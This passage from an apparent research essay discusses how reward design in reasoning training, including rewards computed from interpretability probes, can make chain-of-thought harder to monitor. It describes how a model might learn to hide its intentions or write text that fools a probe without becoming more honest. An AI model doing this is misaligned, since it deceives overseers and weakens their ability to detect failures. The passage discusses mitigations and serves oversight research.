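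Most step-level credit methods apply milder pressure. Li and colleagues' method amplifies a reward that still depends only on the final answer, so the model gains nothing directly by hiding its intentions. A method that rewards particular phrases or penalises certain kinds of step is closer to what Google tested. But even ordinary rewards carry some risk. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that rewards which fail to capture what developers want can make reasoning harder to monitor, and notes that the same network writes both the reasoning and the rewarded output.

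Training on a probe could also make that probe less useful for oversight, because the model might learn to satisfy it without becoming more honest. In 2023, Nanda supported experiments on training with interpretability tools but warned that such training might break the tools and make failures harder to notice. Prasad and colleagues reduce the risk by computing rewards from the activations of the original model, which training does not change. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward by altering its own activations, though it could still learn to write text that fools the probe. Developers could also keep a separate set of probes for monitoring and never use them to compute the reward.
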